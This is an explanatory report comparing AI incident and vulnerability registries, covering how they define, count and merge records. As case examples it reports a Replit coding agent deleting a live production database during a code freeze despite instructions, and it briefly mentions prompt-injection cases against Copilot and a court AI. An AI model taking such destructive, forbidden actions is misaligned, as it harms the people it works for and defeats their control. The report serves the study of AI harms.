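# Interoperability problems among AI incident and vulnerability registries

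## The registries and what it means for them to work together

AI incident and vulnerability registries are public collections of things that have gone wrong, or could go wrong, with AI systems. Some record harms, such as a wrongful arrest after a false facial-recognition match. Others record security weaknesses or attackers' methods. Different organisations built them for different readers, and each has its own entry criteria, numbering and labels. Interoperability is their ability to exchange records and interpret the ones they receive.

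The registries differ most in what a single entry represents, which can be a flaw, an event or a technique. Prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system will read, can be recorded as any of the three. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in one product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant that researchers showed in June 2025 could be made to leak data by a crafted email. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists an event from May 2026 as Incident 1497 of the AI Incident Database, in which a hidden instruction in a Brazilian labour-court petition was reportedly used to try to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. Prompt injection in general is a technique, and it gets one entry in a threat matrix (a structured list of attackers' goals and methods) however often anyone uses it.

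| Registry | What one entry stands for | Run by | Recent size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | An event, with the reports about it | Responsible AI Collaborative | 1,460 incidents in mid-2026; numbering at 1836 or higher in late November |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An AIID incident with added labels | MIT AI Risk Initiative | 1,366 incidents in March 2026 |
| AIAAIC Repository | An incident or controversy | AIAAIC | 2,872 incidents together with AIID, September 2026 |
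| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) | A cluster of news about an incident or hazard | OECD | About 18,935 incidents and hazards, November 2026 |
| Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) | A software vulnerability | MITRE | Hundreds of thousands, few of them about AI |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | An AI flaw, or a report of one | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports, early 2026 |
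| MITRE ATLAS | An attack technique | MITRE | A matrix, not a running count |
| OWASP lists | A category of risk or attack | OWASP Foundation | Ten categories in each "Top 10" |

### Registries of events

The Responsible AI Collaborative manages the AI Incident Database. Anyone may submit a report, usually a news article, and the Collaborative reviews every submission, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Several reports can support one incident. For example, the database's *Large language model developers* listing shows 26 reports for an incident in which lawyers for the businessman Mike Lindell reportedly used generative AI to draft a court brief with nearly 30 defective or fabricated citations.

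Editors also search for incidents themselves. When Atherton, who edits the database, came across manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, he searched back through the local press, and at least a dozen Kosovo incidents entered the database more or less together. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched.

AIID has grown quickly. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, described a collection of over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, reported 1,460 incidents around mid-2026. AIID added 148 incident numbers from May to July, bringing the highest to 1618, and had reached at least 1836 by late November. The highest number is only a rough guide to how many records the database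 holds.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its events from AIID. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a large language model to label each incident in AIID's reports under five taxonomies, without routine human review. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) describes a pilot study in which two people classified 10 incidents independently and then agreed on a common answer, against which the team compared eight models. After the team rewrote one set of instructions, the best model matched that answer at least as closely as the two people had matched each other. With so few incidents, though, changing a single label moves the score on three of the taxonomies by ten percentage points. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the tracker's figures for March 2026 as 5,499 reports and 1,366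 incidents. Adding these to AIID's own total would count the same events twice.

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) records disputes as well as incidents. Its curators work by hand, and like AIID, it accepts submissions from the public (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the records of AIID, AIAAIC and AIM in September 2026 to compare them with what companies tell investors. AIID and AIAAIC together yielded 2,872 incidents since 2016. AIID's incident numbers had reached somewhere between 1618 and 1836 at the time, so AIAAIC probably contributed a thousand or more events that AIID lacks.

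The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) quite differently. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an expert group develops AIM with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. AIM takes its articles from Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem unrelated to AI harms. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so) and unrelated events. As a check, the models then classify the articles individually, and if they classify most of them as hazards, the entry becomes a hazard. Another model writes the title, summary and labels from three of the articles. All these steps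 are automatic, and the OECD does not independently verify what the articles report.

The OECD says in one place that its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) adds around 10 entries a day, and in another that it adds an average of 30. Recent growth fits the higher figure better. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries around the middle of 2026, made up of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, and by 10 November the total was about 18,935. The newer total does not separate incidents from hazards, so readers cannot tell from it how many harms AIM now holds.

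### Registries of flaws

CVE is much older than the others and covers software of every kind. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, runs the program, and authorised organisations, many of them software makers, assign each publicly known vulnerability a number that everyone can use to refer to it. Paeth and colleagues name CVE as an inspiration for AIID. A weakness in an AI product can get a CVE number when it is a security problem in identifiable software, but a chatbot's tendency to insult one group of people does not clearly qualify.

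AVID is meant to have a broader scope, and its entries include ethical and performance failures as well as security ones. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance develops it, and contributors submit the entries. One report describes a model that rates the sentiment of text. When the model was given the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]", its rating was biased depending on the country. The case involves no attacker, and the report doesn't name a victim.

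Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities in AVID, all dated 2022 or 2023, and 10 reports, only two of them from 2025. Better links to other registries would do little for AVID because it has so few entries to link.

### Lists of attack techniques

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, which describes how adversaries attack AI systems. It is based on ATT&CK, MITRE's established catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The techniques in ATLAS include poisoning a model's training data and feeding a model inputs designed to fool it. They come from observed attacks and demonstrations by security researchers, and MITRE decides how to arrange them.

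The OWASP Foundation, a non-profit sustained largely by volunteers, publishes several lists of security risks, including a Top 10 for AI agents (systems that use software tools with some independence). Krawczyk and colleagues describe OWASP's AI Security and Privacy Guide as an overview of attack types and recommended controls, not a vulnerability database.

Entries in a threat matrix such as ATLAS can't meaningfully be added to a count of incidents, because each new technique describes a method that may have harmed no one or a great many people. Threat matrices are useful to the other registries as a source of labels.

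The division into events, flaws and techniques is not strict. The Agent Incident Registry, from Kumar and colleagues at the software company Anaconda, has 487 records of AI-agent failures and weaknesses disclosed since 2022. A record can stand for an event, a whole campaign, a security advisory or a distinct vulnerability. The registry includes both the Copilot demonstration and a coding agent's reported deletion of a company's live database. The total would be hard to interpret without a separate field that marks whether anyone suffered real harm, which someone did in 184 records.

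### Schema, taxonomy and ontology

A registry's schema is the set of fields that a record must or may contain, with their formats and permitted values. In AIID, for example, every record has a number, a title, a description, a date, an alleged deployer, the parties harmed or nearly harmed, and the AI system involved.

A taxonomy is a set of categories for labelling records. AIID hosts several, including one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that sorts harms into tangible and intangible, and one that sorts failures by their technical cause. These labels are optional. Kumar and colleagues note that AIID covers an AI system's autonomy only through one of these taxonomies, so a researcher who wants to compare autonomous systems with supervised ones cannot rely on every record having that information. A crosswalk is a table that maps one set of categories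 onto another. Kumar and colleagues built one from their records to OWASP's categories for agents, and 36 of the 487 records did not map to any of those categories.

A registry's underlying ontology consists of the kinds of thing assumed to exist and the relations allowed between them. AIID's ontology has incidents and AVID's has vulnerabilities, and in both, many reports can belong to one incident or vulnerability. But "report" means different things in the two registries. In AIID it is typically a news article about something that happened, while in AVID it is a concrete instance of a flaw, such as the sentence about the film. A program that paired the two registries by the word "report" would match news articles with test results.

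Renaming a field resolves a schema difference between registries, and a crosswalk resolves part of a taxonomy difference. Ontological differences are harder to resolve because one registry may have no way to represent what the other counts.

### Four levels of interoperability

At the least demanding level, a program can load two registries' data into one table. AIID makes its data easy to load by publishing the database as downloadable snapshots. Even then, details such as dates can be inconsistent. AIAAIC dates its records only to the month or year, whereas AIID usually gives a day. Allmendinger and colleagues checked the news articles cited in the records of 929 incidents with such coarse dates and could narrow down the date for 528 of them.

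Fields must also mean the same thing across registries. AIID has a field for a system's deployer, and the European Union's AI Act uses the same word for whoever uses a system under their own authority. When hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, AIID listed the hackers as deployers alongside Meta. Allmendinger and colleagues followed the Act's definition instead and identified each incident's deployer again from the articles. Such mismatches are easy to miss because the files still open and the columns still line up, but a chart of incidents by deployer mixes companies with the people who attacked them. Sidhu and colleagues point out a larger such mismatch, which is that AIID's definition of an incident includes near harm and the OECD's does not.

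Even when records from different registries agree in format and meaning, two of them may describe the same event. Deciding which ones do is called record linkage. Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article. They then looked for similar wording among records dated within 45 days of each other and used a language model to judge which belonged together. This produced 9,001 incidents from the three registries, 6,129 of them from AIM alone. A shared identifier, like the CVE identifiers used for software vulnerabilities, would spare researchers most of this work.

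Finally, institutions need permission to share. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues explain that reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities, while those about the most powerful general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. MITRE has a site where companies report attacks on AI systems in confidence, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. A common file format would not by itself move any of these records into a public registry.

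### What the evidence has to settle

The OECD's *AI Incidents* says that incident reporting "must be consistent and interoperable globally" if operators and policymakers are to learn from failures elsewhere. Sidhu and colleagues likewise say that inconsistent definitions, categories and reporting practices make incidents harder to compare and learn from. They argue that conflicting legal definitions cause friction because obligations depend on them, but that having several taxonomies can be useful, since one may classify causes and another harms.

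There is also evidence that the obstacle is a lack of data on AI use rather than differences between the registries. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three registries, with effort and help from language models, so the differences do not make it impossible to combine records. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count of incidents from any source mixes up how readily people report harms, how much AI they use, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. The second of these is exposure, the amount of AI use or contact in which a harm could occur. For most kinds of harm, the public has no good figures for exposure, and a shared schema would not supply them.

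Differences among the registries may stop people from adding records together, seeing trends or making policy, and they may block some of these tasks but not others. If incompatibility is the main obstacle, harmonised records should let researchers answer questions that they cannot answer from the separate registries. Even a perfect merger would not be enough to answer those questions if missing reports and missing exposure figures matter more.

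## What each registry accepts as an entry

A registry's definition of an entry determines what anyone can later count, label or merge. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025, and the registries still use different ones. Registries that record events differ most in how they treat near misses, where harm almost happened. Harm is not required for an entry in registries of flaws or attack techniques.

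### Incidents, issues and variants in AIID

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules that AIID's editors now follow. An incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. Editors record what public sources allege without judging whether it is true. They need at least one source that supports the essentials, and they must be able to identify a specific event and an AI system that helped cause the harm.

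AIID's editors test for causation by asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system does not have to be the main cause. If a company's AI programme exposes employees' data because of badly set access controls, the incident falls outside AIID's scope because no AI component caused the exposure.

The threshold for harm is fairly low. A court filing that someone had to correct or an unjustified account suspension can qualify. A chatbot outage does not qualify, however many people complain, unless it has a serious consequence such as interrupting emergency care.

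Near harm also counts as an incident. The editors define it as a case where the AI system helped start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something independent of the system stopped it. For example, it is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power. It usually isn't if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. Paeth and colleagues give Incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights, as a real example of near harm.

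Reports that describe no such event can enter the database as issues. AIID introduced this category in 2022, after two years of unsuitable reports piling up in its review queue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an issue as a harm that people attribute to an AI system but that has not happened yet or that nobody has noticed. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers can fix a vulnerability in server software before it exposes anyone's data. The paper's examples of issues include the news that China had developed an AI "prosecutor" and a finding that small changes to street signs can fool machine-learning systems.

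Some reports were harder to classify. AIID had received at least nine about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints, and the editors were waiting for a known misidentification of a Palestinian before recording an incident. McGregor and colleagues considered treating the system's existence as a harm to people's privacy and their right to non-discrimination. But the human operators might impose the same harms without the system, and then the reports would fail the causation test. Classing the reports as issues would keep them in the database without deciding whether the system caused the harms.

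A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as an incident already in the database and has similar causes and harms. At the checkpoints, each further misidentification would be a variant of the first. Editors therefore don't have to investigate every repetition from scratch, though they may still create a new incident if labeling the event a variant would obscure differences in actors, places or official responses.

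### Incidents and hazards at the OECD

AIM uses definitions that Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote for the OECD. An incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The definition covers four groups of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
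- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Perset and Aranda interpret these groups generously. Health includes mental health, and harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation.

A hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead" to one of the same harms. This includes near misses and, more generally, AI-related risks that could lead to incidents. A hazard can lie in a system's design or training as well as in its operation. The definition sets no minimum probability.

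Press coverage can change the label AIM gives an event, because the OECD's method follows the majority of articles. An event that cost someone money could therefore be labeled a hazard if most of the articles were about what might happen next.

Allmendinger and colleagues screened every AIM report before merging AIM with AIID and AIAAIC. They checked whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system had contributed to it, rather than relying on AIM's classifications.

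### The rules of the other registries

AIAAIC covers incidents and controversies "driven by and relating to AI, algorithms, and automation". "Relating to" is a much weaker link than AIID's causation test. AIAAIC also covers simple automated systems that might not count as AI under the OECD's definition, which requires a system to infer from its input how to generate an output.

AIAAIC has changed its definition of an incident. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) quotes a version that defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The 2025 version, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, adds that the event "causes or potentially causes harm". AIAAIC also accepts controversies, so an entry may not have to meet either definition.

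A CVE entry requires a weakness in a product that someone could exploit to violate the product's security, even if nobody has done so. The product need not contain AI. Specialists still dispute how far this definition covers an AI model itself, as opposed to the software around it.

An AVID entry doesn't have to involve a security problem, and it can cover flaws in datasets, models or systems, according to Agarwal and Nene. ATLAS accepts only attack methods.

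| Registry | Must harm have occurred? | Does near harm count? | Must the matter be public? | What must AI's role be? | Must there be a security problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | For an incident, harm or near harm; for an issue, no | Yes, as an incident | Yes, with a public source | A contributing cause | No |
| OECD AIM | For an incident, yes; for a hazard, no | Yes, as a hazard | Yes, in the news | A direct or indirect cause, actual or plausible | No |
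| AIAAIC | No | Yes, as potential harm | Yes | A cause, or merely related | No |
| CVE | No | Irrelevant | Yes | None needed | Yes, an exploitable weakness |
| AVID | No | Irrelevant | Open | The AI model, dataset or system has the flaw | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | No | Irrelevant | Open | The AI system is the target | Yes, a method of attack |

### The same cases under every rule

Five cases show how much these differences matter. In the first, a coding agent on Replit, a software development platform, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The second and third, both from AIAAIC, are Adobe's training of its Firefly image model on a competitor's images (AIAAIC1449) and scientific journals' publication of papers with AI-written introductions (AIAAIC1395). The fourth is a model that performs worse for one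 group of people. The fifth, the Copilot flaw, differs in that researchers demonstrated it without any documented harm to a customer.

The answers below follow from the wording of the rules. "Incident" or "yes" means a case qualifies, whether or not the registry has a record of it.

| Case | AIID | OECD AIM | AIAAIC | CVE | AVID | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent deletes a database | Incident | Incident | Yes | No, unless an exploitable weakness lay behind it | Open: the flaw might qualify, the event would not | No |
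| Firefly trained on a competitor's images | Outside scope by default | Open: depends on whether the training broke the law | Yes (listed) | No | Open | No |
| Journals publish AI-written introductions | Open: depends on harm | Open: depends on harm | Yes (listed) | No | No | No |
| Model performs worse for one group | Issue if only measured; incident if it affected real decisions | Hazard if only measured; incident if it violated people's rights | Open: may not be "sudden", but could be a controversy | No | Yes | No |
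| Copilot can leak data through a crafted email | Issue | Hazard | Open: potential harm, but perhaps no "disruption" | Yes | Yes | Only if the technique is new |

The Replit deletion qualifies as an entry in all three event registries because an AI system acted, someone lost data, and the event became public. Kumar and colleagues also record it as realised harm in their registry of agent failures. AVID might accept an entry about the agent's failure to follow instructions, but that entry would describe a recurring flaw rather than this deletion.

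The registries differ on the Firefly case. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID's editors to exclude stories in which AI is only the destination for training data, unless a concrete event meets the usual tests. Perset and Aranda say almost the opposite, that development can cause harm before a system is widely in use, for example through training on proprietary information in breach of copyright. Under the OECD's definition, the case could be an incident, a hazard or neither, depending on whether the training infringed anyone's rights. A court might take years to decide that, but AIM's models classify a story within days of the first reports.

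Agarwal and Nene judged that the journal case did not meet the OECD's definition, because it concerned the authors' ethics and the journals' screening. But they used an older wording that covered harm to people, property or the environment and infringements of human rights. The 2024 wording adds harm to communities and includes indirect harm, so someone could now argue that the papers harmed the scientific community.

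AIID's rules don't settle the journal case either. A fabricated citation counts as an incident once a lawyer files it in court, and AIID's editors can list "epistemic integrity" (roughly, people's ability to know what is true) among the interests harmed. But if a machine-written introduction is accurate, it is hard to say whom it harmed.

Whether the model that performs worse for one group counts as an incident depends largely on whether anyone used it. AIID's editors treat a statistical disparity as an issue until they can identify people who were subject to a consequential decision. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalises residents of certain postcodes. The harm is real, and both AIID and the OECD could call it an incident. But nobody affected can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist writes about it,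 and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

Mengesha and colleagues use the credit-scoring case to illustrate a funnel with six filters. Someone must be able to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, keep a record of it and report it. A database must then pick up the report, and finally the case must meet that database's definition. Using the same definition in every registry would not recover this case, because it is lost long before an editor could apply the definition.

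CVE accepts only the Copilot flaw. Its admission rule does not depend on harm, so a shared definition of harm would do little to align CVE with the registries that record events.

### Why the two divisions do not match

An AIID issue is similar to an OECD hazard, but not necessarily the same thing. Paeth and colleagues expected "hazard" to become the dominant term and planned to harmonise AIID's issues with it. Atherton and McGregor's 2026 guide still uses "issue", although it describes an issue as, among other things, a hazard without a qualifying event.

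Changing the name would leave near misses misclassified. If a scammer cloned a relative's voice and a bank employee stopped the victim just before a transfer, AIID's editors would record an incident because an outsider intervened, whereas the OECD would call the same event a hazard.

Converting AI Incident Database (AIID) records to the OECD's categories could affect a substantial share of them. An older set of labels covers 100 AIID incidents, with 41 labelled as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. The 15 near misses would become hazards, and someone would have to reread the reports behind the 44 unclear cases. The sample is too small and too old to give a reliable proportion for the whole database today.

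Mismatches also occur in the other direction. AIID's definition of an issue includes harm that nobody has yet detected, but such harm meets the OECD's definition of an incident if it has happened. For the checkpoint reports, AIID's editors waited for a known misidentification, while under the OECD's wording the surveillance could already be an incident if it violated human rights.

Harms spread across a whole population cause similar trouble. The OECD's definition includes a "circumstance" or a series of events, so a harmful pattern can qualify as an incident even if nobody can isolate a single case. AIID's guide treats a study of such a pattern as an issue if the study identifies no particular events. In practice AIID has sometimes been more flexible, as with Incident 348, in which YouTube reportedly recommended election-fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the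 result. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether any individual viewer was directly harmed.

Some things fit only one of the two schemes. When a malfunctioning robot shuts itself down, AIID's editors usually see no near harm, but the malfunction could still be an OECD hazard if it could plausibly injure someone another time. The OECD has no equivalent of AIID's variants.

A crosswalk that pairs "incident" with "incident" and "issue" with "hazard" would therefore misplace many records. To convert a record correctly, a researcher would need to know whether harm occurred. For AIID's categories, the researcher would also need to know what prevented the harm if none occurred.

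### Whether to include near misses

The main argument for recording near misses is that they can give early warning, exposing the same weakness as an accident while someone can still fix it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk fields monitor near misses systematically, whereas AI has no widely adopted system for doing so, and warn that hazardous conditions may go unnoticed as a result. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also counts near misses as incidents and lists discovering new risks among the uses of incident reports.

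McGregor and colleagues also argue that if a government penalises companies for failing to disclose incidents, a company may hesitate to report an event that might not qualify as one. A lower tier, perhaps with a waiver of penalties, would let the company report the event before it is classified. US aviation already has two tiers. Operators must report accidents, which involve death, injury or sufficient damage, while reporting lesser incidents is generally voluntary.

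One objection to accepting potential harm is that it has no natural limit, since almost any AI system in use could plausibly harm someone. The OECD's hazards include risks as well as events, and they made up more than a third of AIM's entries around mid-2026. AIID tries to restrict such entries by excluding forecasts, thought experiments and general criticism of a product, and by not treating every blocked attack as a near miss. This keeps out speculation, but it also requires editors to judge what would have happened if nobody had stepped in.

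That judgement is especially difficult for harms that nobody can observe directly, such as damage to trust or dignity. Paeth and colleagues note that it can be hard to know whether such a harm occurred or was only a risk. Editors also have limited time, and each borderline report takes time they could spend on a confirmed harm.

Counting potential harms together with actual ones can also distort statistics. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 38 per cent of the 487 records involved real harm. The share was 89 per cent (179 of 202) for attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, but under 2 per cent (5 of 285) for vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. AI agents could therefore appear to be getting safer simply because a registry had started to accept more demonstrations.

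This is a strong reason to mark potential harms separately, but not to leave them out. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), which sets out AIAAIC's categories of harm, proposes that annotators label a harm "actual" if public sources explicitly state that it occurred, and "potential" if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely to occur. Researchers could then exclude potential harms from a count and still study them as warnings.

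The mark would be less useful across registries because they set different thresholds for potential harm. "Reasonably likely" is a stricter standard than the OECD's "could plausibly lead", and AIID's near harm requires an actual chain of events that something outside the system interrupted. A search for potential harms in all three would therefore return three different kinds of record. Annotators also can't always apply the mark, because public reports often don't make clear whether anyone was harmed.

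## How records are counted and matched

Two registries can accept the same events and still count them differently. If a car's driver-assistance software causes a dozen similar crashes, one registry might hold a single record and another twelve. The counting unit, meaning what one record stands for, affects both a registry's total and how easily anyone can find the matching records in other registries.

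### Counting units

AIID counts events, but its editors can't always isolate one. Paeth and colleagues describe reports of car crashes that lack the technical details needed to tell the crashes apart. Incident 711, for example, covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Other Autopilot failures have their own incident numbers, including a case where the software mistook the Moon for a yellow traffic light. Propaganda is also hard to divide into events. One AIID incident is a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, and another is an entire Russian disinformation campaign in Latin America.

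Records vary in how much harm they cover. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. AIID has one incident for the scandal, though an editor could reasonably have made one for each family.

Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found 12 matching incidents from 2025, which their software estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of the harm. Two broad reports accounted for nearly all of that estimate. One was a statement from OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

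AIM's unit is a cluster of news articles, so its count depends on when the press writes about an event. According to the OECD, AIM adds articles to an event for up to four days after the event first appears, and later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Coverage of a lawsuit or an official report can therefore produce a second entry months after the first. As a partial safeguard, AIM compares each new event with the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar, and a language model decides whether they belong together. The OECD does not say how many duplicates this catches.

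AIM can also make the opposite mistake of combining unrelated events in a single entry. The OECD's entry *Microsoft Copilot and xAI Grok AI Incidents* (2026) covers both a security flaw in Microsoft Copilot and the Grok chatbot's creation of sexualised images of women and minors.

These errors can distort a trend. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. AIID's matches included two individual cases in 2024 and six in 2025. AIM's raw entries rose almost tenfold, whereas individual cases tripled in both registries. With so few cases, though, this agreement could be a coincidence.

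The Agent Incident Registry has written rules for when to create separate records. Kumar and colleagues give a campaign one record, however many malicious files or victims it involves. They record a vulnerability and its later exploitation separately only if the exploitation has its own source and raises a separate question of real harm.

Even a list of techniques can be counted in more than one way, depending on whether narrower entries are counted separately. The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has an entry for acquiring public AI artifacts, with narrower entries under it for acquiring datasets and acquiring models. All three have their own identifiers.

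| Registry | Counting unit | What can raise the total | What can lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | A harmful event, or sometimes a connected series | Separate records for similar failures of one system | One record for a whole campaign or group of crashes |
| OECD AIM | A cluster of news articles | Late coverage of an old event; general articles about a problem | One entry for unrelated events |
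| Agent Incident Registry | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | Separate records for a flaw and its exploitation | One record for a campaign with many victims |
| CVE | A vulnerability | Several flaws in one product | One record for a flaw that affects many customers |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique | Separate identifiers for narrower forms of a technique | One entry however often attackers use the technique |

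### How Allmendinger and colleagues merged three registries

To merge AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, Allmendinger and colleagues needed one definition of an incident. They followed AIID and counted each harmful event or continuous episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits, investigations, fines or recalls. An AIM entry about a lawsuit would therefore count as part of the same incident as the original harm.

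They took records from the three registries in early September 2026 and processed them in six steps:

1. They joined records that shared an AIID number or the web address of an article.
2. They screened the AIM events that had no match in AIID or AIAAIC. A language model dropped those that involved no actual harm or no AI.
3. They grouped records with similar dates and wording into candidate clusters.
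4. A language model read the titles, dates and summaries in each cluster and divided the records into incidents.
5. They checked separately for matches among AIID and AIAAIC records, and for incidents that the clustering might have cut in two.
6. They gave each incident the identifier of its AIID or AIAAIC record, or of its earliest record if it had neither.

The third step reduces the number of pairs to examine, since 10,000 records form about 50 million possible pairs, too many to check one by one. The team looked for candidate matches only among records dated within 45 days of each other. They compared titles and summaries using a standard similarity measure that gives rare words more weight than common ones. Scores run from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1, for texts that use the same words in the same proportions. Records needed a score of at least 0.2 to enter the same cluster.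 This threshold can be low because the step only proposes matches.

In the fourth step, Allmendinger and colleagues instructed the model to join records about the same occurrence, the same continuous episode, or a response to either. It had to separate similar events that happened on different occasions and similar harms by different actors. When a match was uncertain, it had to keep the records apart, because the researchers reasoned that a false match loses an incident from the data, while a missed match only leaves a duplicate.

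The team was especially cautious with AIID and AIAAIC, whose human curators had already decided what counted as a separate incident. In the fourth step, the model was not allowed to merge two records from these registries. In the fifth, it compared pairs of these records if their similarity was at least 0.3. Whenever it judged a pair to be the same incident, the team repeated the comparison twice without showing the model its first answer, and used the majority answer of the three.

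Of the 9,001 resulting incidents, 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC together and 6,129 from AIM alone. An AIM record that matched an AIID or AIAAIC incident became part of that incident and did not add to the 6,129, so the two totals don't show how many incidents AIM shares with the other registries.

### Errors in matching

A merger can join records of different events or fail to join records of the same event. Allmendinger and colleagues report high agreement between their coders on the labels they gave incidents after the merger, but that agreement doesn't measure either kind of matching error.

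The coders were two language models, with a human coder as a check. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The main model and the human reached 0.92 on 100 incidents. The two models independently labelled a tenth of the incidents three times, and their agreement ranged from 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk and from 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed the system. These scores do not show whether the coders caught duplicates, because both could label two records of the same event perfectly without noticing the match.

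The method probably leaves more duplicates than false matches. The model keeps doubtful records separate, and the repeated checks cover only pairs it has classified as the same, so they can't catch duplicates it missed.

The 45-day window could cause further missed matches because the registries date their records differently. AIID uses the date of the incident and AIM uses the date of the news report. Among the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could compare with company filings and for which both dates were known, the registry's date came a median of 117 days after the harm began. Two records with dates far apart would still match if they cited the same article, but might not if they cited different ones.

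For example, the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* listing includes an incident, dated 4 July 2025, about a flaw that let users open files without leaving an entry in the audit log. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) appears to describe the same flaw, but AIM dates it 20 August, 47 days later, which would put the two records two days outside the window. In this merger the screening step might have removed the AIM entry anyway, since it describes a risk and not a harm, but the same gap could keep two records of a real injury from being matched.

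Duplicates generally affect totals more than proportions. If 5 per cent of the 6,129 AIM incidents were duplicates of AIID or AIAAIC incidents, the total would fall by about 306, to roughly 8,695. The proportion of incidents involving privacy, for example, would hardly change unless duplicates were much more common for that type of harm. To measure the error, researchers could have people search all three registries for matches to a random sample of records, then compare their findings with the model's results. They would need to include pairs that the clustering step never proposed.

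Kumar and colleagues relied more on people when they reduced 602 candidate records to 487. They proposed matches based on shared identifiers, sources, vendors, dates and titles, and a curator reviewed each match. They recorded each decision so that other researchers could check it. This manual process would take much longer for a collection of AIM's size.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

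Matching errors matter most when researchers use the overlap between two registries to estimate how many incidents neither has recorded. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose that one registry has 1,000 incidents, another has 3,000, and 500 are in both. The first registry has recorded 500 of the second's 3,000, or one sixth. If it has also recorded one sixth of all incidents, there must be 6,000 in total:

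1,000 × 3,000 ÷ 500 = 6,000

Together the registries hold 3,500 different incidents, so an estimated 2,500 are missing from both.

Now suppose that researchers miss a fifth of the matches and find only 400:

1,000 × 3,000 ÷ 400 = 7,500

If analysts failed to match 100 pairs of records that describe the same incident, they would count 3,600 different incidents in the two registries instead of 3,500, an error of less than 3 per cent. But their estimate of the incidents missing from both registries would rise from 2,500 to 3,900. Keeping doubtful pairs apart is sensible when building a merged collection, but it would bias this estimate upwards.

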